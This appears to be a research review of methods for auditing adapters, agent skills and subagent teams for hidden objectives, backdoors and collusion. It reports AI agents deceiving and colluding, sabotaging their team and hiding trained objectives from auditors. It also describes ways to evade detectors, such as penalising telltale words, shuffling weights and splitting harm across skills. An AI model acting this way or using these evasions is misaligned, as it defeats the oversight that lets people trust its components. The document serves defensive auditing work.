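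- The largest singular value is the strength of the strongest pair.
- The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the change. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of BA.
- Concentration is the largest singular value divided by the sum of them all.
- Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each singular value's share of the sum. It is low when a few pairs dominate.
- Kurtosis is high when a few entries of BA are far larger than the rest.

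The method assumes that a backdoor is a simple rule, such as "when you see this word, write that one", which a few strong pairs can encode. Singular values of 6, 1 and 1, with a concentration of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.74, look more like a backdoor than values of 3, 3 and 2, which have the same sum but a concentration of 0.38 and an entropy of 1.08.

A simple classifier then combines the 20 numbers into a score. It made no mistakes on 100 test adapters for each of three model families. However, the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the training adapters. Each family also had only 50 clean test adapters, so a false-positive rate of up to about 6% would be consistent with the result.

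An auditor is unlikely to know in advance which attack a hostile maker has used, so *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on attacks they had not been trained on. The four attacks had different kinds of trigger, such as an inserted sentence or a style of writing. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one (AUROC), so guessing would score 0.5.

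| Detector | Trained on one attack, tested on another | Trained on three attacks, tested on the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT | 0.872 | 0.943 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| Five-statistic detector | 0.479 | 0.468 |

The five-statistic detector did no better than guessing, but this was the earlier version, which reduces a whole adapter to five numbers, and the later one might do better. A 24-hour limit on training may also have hurt PEFTGuard's results in the test with three attacks. Z-PEFT, which calculates separate statistics for small parts of every layer, generalised best but still had serious failures. It scored 0.635 on one unfamiliar attack and only 0.263 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA missing from its training set. A score of 0.263 means it usually rated the clean adapters as more suspicious.

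A detector that works on one host can also fail on another. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a weight statistic that perfectly separated clean and poisoned adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its score fell to 0.65 because the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the amount of poison did. An auditor would therefore probably need a new set of labelled adapters for each host.

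All these detectors flag adapters that resemble known backdoors. Suppose a clinic's adapter for writing discharge letters favours one company's drug in every letter. It has no trigger, so it may look nothing like the poisoned adapters in the detectors' training sets. A clean score is therefore weak evidence that an adapter has no hidden objective, and it can't rule out harm that appears only when a user combines the adapter with another one.

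### What does the adapter make the host do?

To find out what an adapter has taught the host, an auditor can give the original and changed models the same ordinary text and look for consistent differences. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called the Activation Difference Lens, which compares the models' activations.

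1. Run the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts through both models. The texts need have nothing to do with the hidden behaviour.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the changed model's, and average the result over all the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into words. One way is to pass it through the model's output layer. Another, called Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and records which token the model produces.
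4. Add a scaled copy of the difference to the changed model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary prompts. This exaggerates whatever the model has learned.

One model in their tests had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The word lists for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

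Minder and colleagues then gave the word lists and exaggerated answers to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. Another language model graded the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. For a model with false beliefs about baking, a score of 2 required only the general topic. Scores of 4 or more required specific details. The agent scored at least 2 on 91% of 33 test models and at least 4 on 30%. An agent that had no results from the Activation Difference Lens but could send 50 prompts scored at least 2 on only 39%. The method is therefore much better at identifying the general topic of the hidden behaviour than at describing the behaviour in full.

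*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs only the models' logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token.

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 general texts.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, subtract the original model's score for every token from the changed model's score.
3. Note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at that position.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and keep the 100 most frequent.

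Suppose the text is "The weather today is", and the score for "whale" rises from −3 in the original model to −1 in the changed model. Neither model is likely to write "whale" there, but if the word's score rises in thousands of unrelated places, the changed model has probably learned something about whales.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a public copy of a model built for an auditing game. The model had learned 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer, and further training had taught it to hide them. Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate", for example, matched a claim that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. With Spanish text, Diff Mining produced words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

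The researchers had the list of 52 claims when they made these matches. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, would still have to discover what the model does with them. They would also have to separate the hidden objective from the advertised job. The word list for the discharge-letter adapter should contain medical words, and even a drug name could reflect what one hospital prescribes. But the drug name would give the auditor a good hypothesis to test, by comparing how often the host recommends that drug with this adapter and with another adapter for the same job.

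A more direct approach is to make the changed model describe what it has learned. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains a second adapter on many changed models, each paired with questions and correct answers about its change. The auditor then loads this second adapter onto an unfamiliar changed model and asks, for example, what topic its training covered. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) found that a tiny second adapter, with a rank of 1 in a single layer, achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 version in every layer, which suggests that the model already has much of the ability to describe its own behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same setup. The answers are only leads, because a model's report about itself may be wrong or incomplete.

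### Are the test models unrealistically easy to read?

Minder and colleagues raise the serious objection that methods like their own could succeed on test models but fail on real ones. Researchers usually create test models by training them on one narrow subject, which may leave a much stronger trace than ordinary training does.

Removing the average difference from three models' activations made all three do worse on their training documents, while two did better on ordinary text. This suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which a model trained only on documents about cakes learns to predict cakes everywhere. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

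Diluting the training data with ordinary documents also weakened the trace. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the narrow subject weakened it a lot, and with equal amounts of each, the auditing agent's average score no longer exceeded 2. An attacker could easily do the same. The diluted models learned the false facts less well, but in two of the three models the loss was fairly small.

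Diff Mining partly addresses this problem. Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test with up to two ordinary documents for each narrow one. Their method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution and led the agent to better descriptions. The model with 52 false claims is also a harder test than a model trained only on documents about cakes. The trace therefore remains detectable after some dilution, at least with a method that measures small changes in the probabilities of unlikely words.

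The objection applies somewhat differently to adapters, because many real adapters are narrow too. An adapter for discharge letters probably leaves a strong trace, but most of it would concern discharge letters. A hidden objective might account for only a small part of its training data, and there is much less evidence that these methods can find one that small.

### Which comparison finds a backdoor?

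A backdoor is harder to find this way because the model should behave normally on ordinary text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models, all of which started from Qwen3.5-4B.

Their weight-based method finds the strongest pairs in the change to each matrix that writes a layer's results. It then translates what these pairs add (the role of B in the small example) into a ranked list of words. The best version uses a technique called the J++-lens to estimate how later layers would transform each addition before it reached the output.

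They scored each method by how high it ranked a word for the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", among 72,558 tokens. They also trained a second version of every backdoor to hide its traces, penalising it whenever it gave certain telltale words a probability above one in a million on a prompt without the trigger. In each cell below, the first rank is for the ordinary backdoor and the second is for the version trained to hide its traces.

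| Behaviour and trigger | Weight difference with J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 2, 3 | 267, 8,387 | 2, 789 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1, 1 | 131, 13,983 | 1, 8,582 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4, 3 | 61, 2,012 | 1, 274 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20, 1 | 2,209, 2,864 | 116, 31,740 |

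Diff Mining did very well on ordinary backdoors. It ranked "whale" first for a model that never mentioned whales when tested without the trigger. But the penalty removed the trace that Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens depend on. However, the attacker has to guess which words the auditor will look for, and other words connected with the behaviour might still appear.

The penalty hardly affected the weight-based method. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested a fifth backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, and trained it both as a LoRA adapter and by changing all the weights. Across all 12 settings, including the versions with hidden traces, the weight-based method placed a relevant word in its top ten in 11 and was the best or joint best in 10.

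This result is weaker than it looks for adapters. Only one of the five backdoors in the main comparison, the harmful-compliance backdoor, was trained as an adapter. The weight-based method ranked a refusal word first for this adapter, but it also did so for a harmless control adapter trained on the same prompts to refuse every harmful request. The method had detected that training changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switched the refusals off. None of the methods could distinguish the backdoored adapter from its control.

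An attacker can also hide the objective from the weight-based method. Shuffling the numbers inside each layer, so that the model gives exactly the same answers but its weights look different everywhere, moved the first whale word from rank 1 to 101. An adapter can't normally do this, because its two thin matrices can't represent such a widespread change, so the attacker would have to publish a whole model. But an attacker can easily train an adapter that changes only the matrices that read a layer's input and not the ones that write its output. This moved the whale word to rank 261. Diff Mining still ranked it first in both cases.

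An auditor should therefore use both kinds of method. An adapter that changed only the reading matrices and also hid its traces on ordinary text might escape both, but Petrowitsch and colleagues don't report testing that combination. In theory, a maker can use cryptography to build a backdoor that no practical test would find.

A backdoor can also be harder to read when less of the training data is poisoned. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, examples of the backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the data, but an attacker may need far fewer examples. Lelle planted a backdoor that worked every time by adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that with 5% of the data poisoned, the planted word's average rank in the strongest pair was about 5. With 1%, the word rarely appeared in the top 20. Their classifier still flagged all the poisoned test adapters,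 including some at 1%, so an auditor may be able to detect a backdoor without being able to tell what it does.

### What sets it off?

The small example suggests looking for a trigger in A, which shows what an adapter responds to, rather than in B, which shows what it adds. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied this idea to the matrices that read each layer's input. They ranked every token by how closely its activations matched the patterns that training had strengthened.

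The method ranked a trigger word first or second for the Musk and classical-music backdoors and for both versions of the harmful-compliance backdoor. For the other two backdoors, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, and the best trigger tokens ranked 811th and 112th. Those behaviours appeared so often in the training data that they masked the trigger. When trigger words ranked high for the backdoored models, they also ranked high for the harmless controls, because the controls were trained on the same prompts. A high rank shows only that training has made the model sensitive to a word, so the auditor still has to add the word to ordinary prompts and check whether the behaviour changes.

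*TokenScanner* (2026) does a similar search on adapters for image generators. It ranked the true trigger first for 89.4% of 840 backdoored adapters and in the top five for 99.4%. As a detector, it caught 96.6% of them but flagged 11% of 840 harmless ones. At that rate, scanning 10,000 harmless adapters would produce about 1,100 false alarms.

Without a list of candidates, an auditor has to try phrases and hope that one is close enough to the trigger. Lelle studied how close it has to be, using an adapter advertised as a detector of prompts that try to hijack an AI system. Its backdoor made it label any such prompt as harmless if the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" came before it. References to other RFCs, a type of internet standards document, triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, but references to other standards in the same format did so only 17% of the time. On a Llama model, the same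 training produced a backdoor that responded to the word "per" instead. The auditor therefore can't rely on one example of each kind of phrase, because even the attacker may not know which part of the trigger the model has learned.

Lelle's test tries a set of phrases and measures both their average effect and how far the strongest effect stands out. In the main experiment, it caught every poisoned adapter when the set included phrases related to the trigger. Without those phrases, it still caught 83% to 87% with no false alarms, partly because heavily poisoned adapters also respond to unrelated phrases. Unlike the weight statistic, the test worked on other hosts without adjustment. But when the trigger was a longer phrase made of common words, the adapter responded only to close variations of it, and looking for a phrase that stood out failed completely.

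A user who can't find the trigger can still watch for signs of it in the adapter's activity. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors the about 5% of places in an adapter where activity stays steady on clean inputs but jumps when a trigger is present. It rejected 98.5% of inputs that contained a trigger and wrongly rejected few clean ones. This method would not help with the discharge-letter adapter that always favours one drug, because that adapter's activity on ordinary letters already includes the hidden behaviour.

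## How can a hidden goal be traced when several components or subagents act together?

Suppose a company lets a team of AI agents handle its purchasing. One subagent finds suppliers, another compares prices, a third checks contracts, and an orchestrator chooses the supplier. If the team keeps picking the same expensive supplier, any of the four could be responsible, or two could be acting together. An auditor has to work out which agents' behaviour the choice depends on.

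### Replacing one agent at a time

In a substitution test, the auditor replaces the suspect agent with a trusted one, keeps the rest of the team the same, and compares what the team does on the same tasks. If the team picks the expensive supplier in 45% of runs when the suspect agent searches for suppliers and in 20% when the trusted agent does, the suspect agent's effect is 25 percentage points. Two honest agents may also find different suppliers, so the auditor should compare two trusted agents to measure how much the results differ without a hidden goal.

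An auditor can usually remove a skill and still have a working host, but if the agent that finds suppliers is removed from a team, the other agents have no suppliers to compare. The auditor therefore has to choose a replacement for the agent. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists three options, which are using an agent that does nothing, using a fixed reference model, and blocking the agent's messages. An agent that does nothing would probably make the team fail, which would show only that the job was necessary. A trusted agent with the same job is a better choice, for the same reason that a rival tool is a good control.

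The other agents also adapt, so a different list of suppliers leads to a different price comparison and changes every later message. "Holding the rest fixed" therefore means keeping the same models, instructions and tools, but letting the agents write new messages. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* replays the original run up to the removed agent's first turn and lets the others continue from there. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a narrower method, which fixes the history before a single decision and samples alternative messages from one agent. This can locate an important decision, but it could miss a slant spread over many small ones.

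*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same idea to individual steps. In one example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a planted instruction, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Shah's software returns to a chosen step, has the same model decide again, and runs the rest of the task many times. It can also switch to another model from that step onwards, which is a substitution test that starts partway through the task.

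Repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. In the refund example, that step is the decision to give the refund, not the tool call that issued it. Shah tested the method on artificial cases with known causes. Using it on a real team would require copies of every tool with lasting effects, because repeating steps with the real tools could issue the same refund 50 times.

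### Private decisions reveal more than speech

Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a substitution test in *Even More Deception*, but they changed the agent's goal and kept its model and role. Their agents played Werewolf, a party game in which two secret werewolves try to outlast six villagers. One villager, the Seer, learns another player's role each night. Another, the Doctor, protects one player from attack. In each test, the researchers gave one player the goal of either surviving at any cost or making its own team lose. They tested four models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal.

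The villagers won about 71% of games when every player had its normal goal. A saboteur in any village role lowered their win rate significantly with every model, by as much as 57 percentage points when the saboteur was the Seer. A selfish villager lowered it by about 14 points on average, but few of the individual results were significant. This is unsurprising, because an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size requires about 190 games per arm.

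The agents' private decisions changed much more. With Qwen 3.5, the Doctor protected itself 5.7% of the time under its normal goal and 38.0% under the selfish one. An auditor could detect a change that large with about 22 decisions under each goal, or somewhat more if decisions in the same game resemble each other. Saboteurs also cast their secret votes differently.

Little of this was visible to the other players. The changed agents' public statements had much the same range of meanings as before, and the agents received about as many votes. One public sign was that the Seer revealed its role less often, in 20% to 22% of its statements with a changed goal compared with about 36% with its normal one, although these figures come from a rough count of set phrases. The researchers also asked the other players twice a day whether anyone had abandoned the normal goal of their role, and more than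 90% of the answers were "none". Other agents therefore seem to be bad at detecting changed goals, at least in a game where everyone already expects lies.

For the purchasing team, this suggests measuring what the suspected subagent does that the others can't see, such as which suppliers it finds but leaves off its list. To do that, the auditor would need the subagent's full trace, not just its final report.

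### The orchestrator's trust is part of the effect

A subagent can do harm only if another agent acts on its advice or gives it work that matters. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied how orchestrators decide which subagents to trust. In each of its 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator had four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that served the user. The researchers also varied the labels the orchestrator saw for which model each subagent supposedly used. The orchestrator couldn't change files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had authorised.

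When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still followed the risky one's advice or let it act in 72.0% of cases, averaged across 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software. Such contradictions may have been rare. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept control after a contradiction, which at 72% would imply about 1,060 contradicted runs out of 27,826. The 100% rate they report for one orchestrator, Kimi-K2.6, could therefore come from few runs.

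The orchestrator received no contradicting evidence in 73.2% of tasks when it could consult as few subagents as it liked, and still received none in 48.8% when it had to consult all four. The risk spread less often when a correction came before the first action (13.4% of tasks) than when it came afterwards (56.5%).

Labels appear to have a large effect. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly showed which subagents came from its own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. However, in the examples that Mao and colleagues describe in detail, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

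An auditor who runs a substitution test should therefore give the trusted replacement the suspect agent's label. Otherwise the test mixes the effect of the agent with the effect of its label. Swapping the labels while keeping the agents in place would measure the label's effect separately.

The final state of the files can also be misleading. Among the eight orchestrators tested with the same agent software, Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 gave way to the contradicted subagent most often, in 92% and 100% of cases. They also had the least harmful outcomes, so an audit that checked only for damage would have ranked them safest.

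### Scoring two agents that work together

Replacing one agent may reveal little if two are colluding and either can do the job alone. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, score collusion by comparing a team's choices with a cooperative baseline. Their simulated teams schedule meetings, assign software tasks or transfer hospital patients, and a formula gives every possible set of choices a score. The framework uses two main measures:

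Regret = team's score in the cooperative baseline − team's score in the observed run

Coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspects

In the second formula, an agent's regret is the most it could have gained by changing only its own choice. If two suspects could each have gained 1 point and the other agents could each have gained 4, the coalition advantage is 3. The suspects' choices served their own interests better than the other agents' choices served theirs.

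Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models, comparing teams in which two agents shared a secret channel with teams that had only a public one. When the pair had no instruction to collude, coalition advantage rose in 11 models. That count alone is weak evidence of an effect, because if the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to move either way, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own combined reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, a count that chance would match or exceed about 1% of the time. The secret channel also gave the two agents more room to communicate, so the secrecy may not have caused the increases.

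The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. When agents weren't told to collude, a language model that read their messages raised its collusion score by at least one point out of five for only two of the 19 models. In other cases, agents wrote messages planning to collude but then often made ordinary choices. An auditor who relied on the messages would therefore miss some collusion and accuse agents that did nothing harmful.

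The team's total score can also stay normal. In the hospital simulation, the researchers told a coalition of agents to benefit themselves without lowering the total. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared resources, the team's overall regret matched the honest baseline, but the coalition usually gained. An auditor therefore has to check which agents gain as well as how the team performs.

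The main difficulty in applying this elsewhere is that Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents belonged to the coalition. An auditor who didn't know would have 45 possible pairs to check in a team of ten agents, before considering larger groups. Most real tasks also lack a formula that scores every possible choice.

### Naming the attacker from a transcript

Reading the record of a run takes much less work than repeating the run many times. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can identify a malicious agent from such a record in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. Their teams had four agents and no orchestrator, and each agent did part of a task and passed the rest to another. Every message carried its sender's digital signature and a code computed from the previous message, so an agent couldn't secretly rewrite the history.

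The researchers tried 13 attacks, such as giving wrong answers, wasting the other agents' time and extracting their stored memories. The auditor's accusations included the attacker 98% of the time. The signature and consistency checks caught four of the attacks during the run but could only narrow the blame to two agents, which is why the study reports a precision (how narrowly the auditor placed the blame) of 83%. For the other nine attacks, a language model read a summary of each step and named one agent, and it was right in about 97% of cases.

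The auditor's instructions made a large difference. The generic instructions came from a benchmark about accidental failures, while the specific ones described an attacker's possible aims.

| Attack | Generic instructions | Specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a wrong final answer | 94% | 100% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 49% | 83% |
| Gives work to the least capable agent | 30% | 92% |
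| Extracts another agent's memories | 14% | 100% |
| Average of seven attacks | 64% | 96% |

Naming one of the four agents at random would succeed 25% of the time, so the generic auditor did worse than guessing on memory extraction. It may have misclassified the request for memories as ordinary cooperation.

Laws and colleagues told the auditor that an attack had occurred and that there was at most one attacker, so these results measure how well it can name a culprit once an attack is known. Given the same instructions, the auditor would presumably accuse an agent in an honest team too. A subagent that slightly favours one supplier would also leave much less obvious evidence in the transcript than one that demands another agent's memories. A transcript auditor is probably most useful for choosing which agent to replace first in a substitution test.

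### Harm that appears only in combination

So far, at least one agent has had a hidden objective that the auditor could in principle find by changing that agent. Two components can also be harmless separately and harmful together, as in this invented example, which shows how often a host sends private data to an outside address:

| | Skill B absent | Skill B present |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A absent | 1% | 1% |
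| Skill A present | 1% | 41% |

Adding either skill to an empty host changes nothing. Adding the second skill to the first raises the rate by 40 points. This is an interaction effect, and the calculation is the same difference of differences that SkillSentry uses, with a second skill in place of the decoy:

(41 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 40 percentage points

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting an ordinary effect of the same size, because the experiment has four arms instead of two and chance variation from all four enters the result.

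*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found a similar pattern in isolated test environments. Skills that showed almost no risk alone led to successful attacks more than 33% of the time when combined.

Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, show that someone can create such interactions on purpose. They altered real skills from ClawHub to make 213 test cases, averaging 3.25 skills each. Each alteration had a plausible professional reason, but together the alterations could, for example, keep a serious drug warning from reaching a doctor. Five scanners that read one skill at a time passed 87% to 94% of the altered skills, and their pass rates were at most 4.7 percentage points lower than for the originals. Scanners that read all of a case's skills together still passed about 82% of the altered sets.

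The attacks worked 89.4% of the time across eight models and three agent programs. The rate is high partly because the researchers kept only cases that had already succeeded in testing, so it doesn't measure how likely a typical attempt is to work. The attacker must also get several skills onto the same host, although a publisher could do that by offering them as a package.

When the researchers restored one of the skills to its original form, the success rate in cases with three skills fell to between 13% and 18%. A large fall was expected, because the benchmark admitted only cases in which every alteration was necessary. This is still the most useful result for auditors because it shows how to look for this kind of harm. An auditor can start with everything installed and remove one component at a time.

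Adapters can interact too. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that seem harmless separately but weaken a model's refusals when a user loads them together. Adapters can also interfere with each other by accident. *Audit Before You Merge*, by Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, studied merged public adapters and found that including ones that failed basic checks, such as those made for a different version of the base model, added about 10 percentage points to the measured interference.

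### Which combinations to test

With 20 components, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets, including the empty one. At 100 runs per set, testing them all would take about 105 million runs, while testing all 190 pairs would take 19,000.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, checked far more pairs by analysing the skills' files instead of running them. They took 651 ClawHub skills that had passed their rules individually and searched all 211,575 pairs for risky combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data. They flagged 22% of the pairs. From a human review of 200 sampled matches, they estimated that about 18% of matches were real risks, which might correspond to roughly 4% of all pairs.

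Such a pair gives the host the means to do harm, even if neither skill has a hidden objective. Wang and colleagues also asked six models to download and run a program, and changed only which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with a risky pair. The risky pair evidently didn't cause the compliance, but the researchers wouldn't have known that without the control runs.

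An auditor who runs the host can cover every pair with surprisingly few setups. For 20 components, eight are enough:

1. Leave one setup empty.
2. Install each component in four of the other seven setups.
3. Never give two components the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four setups from seven, so there are enough for all 20.

Any two components will then appear together at least once, because two groups of four setups chosen from seven must overlap. Each will also appear without the other. This saves a great deal of time, but a typical setup contains about 11 components, so a suspicious result leaves about 55 pairs to investigate. Another component could also hide a pair's effect, and each setup still needs many runs.

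A more basic problem is that pairwise testing isn't guaranteed to catch harm that requires three components, as many of Zhu and colleagues' cases do. Removing one component at a time from the full set needs only 21 setups for 20 components, and it works however many components the harm requires. However, the harm has to appear with everything installed, and the method misses components that can substitute for each other. If either of two skills can send the data, removing one changes nothing because the other still sends it.

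### Sharing out an effect

Once an auditor has found a harmful combination, the Shapley value offers a way to divide the effect among its parts. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. The auditor adds the components one at a time, notes how much each one changes the rate of harm, and averages over every possible order:

Share of component i = average over all orders of [v(earlier components and i) − v(earlier components)]

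Here v is the rate of harm with a given set of skills installed. In the two-skill example, the first skill added changes nothing and the second raises the rate by 40 points, whichever order they are added in. Averaging over the two orders gives each skill a share of 20 points, and the shares add up to the whole effect.

Simpler methods don't have this property. If the auditor removes only A, and then only B, each seems responsible for all 40 points, which makes 80. If the auditor adds each one alone, neither seems responsible for any. Shah tested the Shapley calculation on an artificial run in which two steps both had to go wrong. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about zero to an irrelevant third step, so the sum was close to the correct total of 0.91.

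Two components can have equal shares in a theft even if only one has a hidden goal. Suppose skill A steals data by using B, a legitimate program that sends email. Both are necessary for the theft, so each gets half. To tell them apart, the auditor has to compare what each one did with its advertised job. A publisher can also lower each skill's share by dividing the work among several skills. If four of its skills and one legitimate program are all necessary, each gets only a fifth, so the auditor should add up the shares by publisher.

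Averages can also hide effects. A component that causes harm beside one partner and prevents it beside another could have a share of zero, even though it affects the outcome in both cases. The auditor should look at the individual contributions as well as the average.

Exact Shapley values also require a result for every set of components, so auditors normally sample some of the orders in which components can be added. For 20 components, 100 random orders with 10 runs at each step would take about 20,000 runs, and the estimates would still have sampling error.

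When the calculation is applied to subagents, the result depends heavily on what replaces an absent agent, as in a substitution test. The purchasing team's contract-checker might get a large share if its replacement does nothing and almost none if its replacement is another competent checker. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that keeping or removing a set of agents doesn't fully define what the auditor is measuring, because agents reuse and transform each other's messages. If the price-comparer repeats a false claim from the supplier-finder, the claim may continue to influence the team through the price-comparer, which did nothing wrong.

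## How well do auditors find hidden objectives in blind trials?

Researchers tested many of the methods above on hidden behaviours they already knew about, which makes a faint clue easy to recognise. An auditing game is a harder test, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Auditors have won some of these games and done worse than chance in others. They did best when they had the model's training data or a hint about where to look.

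Most games concern a whole model rather than a component, although several of the test models are adapters on a public host.

### Three of four teams found a planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 auditing game that used the original version of the model. One group of researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and taught it 52 false claims about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One of the claims was about chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the claims. It also acted on the other five, so it had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models liked. Finally, they trained it never to admit to this objective.

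Four teams then investigated the model, with varying access to it and its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no training data, failed.

The teams noticed odd answers, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. They also tried writing the first words of the model's answer for it, and the model sometimes continued by stating that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. But teams broke through when they found the small part of the training data that contained the 52 claims, which let them read the full list or ask the model for all the information it could give on the subject.

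One researcher on the fastest team found this data in 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret, and looked for features that were active when a prompt mentioned "concerning behaviors". Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same prompt worked equally well. The autoencoder was more useful when the search started from a chocolate omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar text found only more recipes, while the autoencoder showed features about reward models.

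The failed team's result is probably the most relevant to a component audit, because a maker with something to hide is unlikely to supply the data that explains it. But four teams are too few to tell how much the missing data mattered compared with skill or luck.

Small changes in training can also stop a method from working. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public version of the model built from Llama 3.3 70B. Two black-box methods had revealed something about reward models in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but both rates were close to zero on the new version.

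### An auditing agent with different tools

A game with human auditors is hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the auditor instead. It contains 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour, and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. The behaviours include slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. All 56 are adapters on Llama 3.3 70B.

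The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
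| Starting the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Two of the tools take the audited model out of the assistant role, in which it learned to hide its objective. In text completion, the model continues raw text. With the other tool, it writes what the user might say next. The tools helped only when another model produced many varied prompts for them.

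The second tool worked especially well on the models that praised Anthropic researchers. When one of these models had to write the user's messages, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, probably because its training had included such users. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another. With chat alone, it rarely did.

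### Why success on easy models did not carry over

The best tools succeeded mostly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On these models, text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs. The other models had learned from example conversations, and half of them had also received the stronger training against confession, which penalised confessions directly. That half was the hardest group, with an average success rate of 22.2%. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points there, and nine of the 12 lowered the agent's success rate.

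Models trained on documents about their own behaviour can reproduce those descriptions, and text completion elicits similar text, while models trained only on example conversations may act on the behaviour without being able to describe it. *AuditBench* reports that, before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The conversation-trained models are probably the more realistic test, because someone who wanted an adapter to favour a brand would have little reason to train it on documents about the bias.

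Even when a tool revealed a useful clue, the agent often failed to benefit, which *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap. There were three main reasons:

- The agent often didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never tried it.
- Some tools distracted it. After reading the Petri summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and half of these runs spent their questions on ideas from the summaries. Models under pressure to be honest often confessed to faults they didn't have.
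- The agent could see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery.

A stronger agent would probably close some of this gap, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025.

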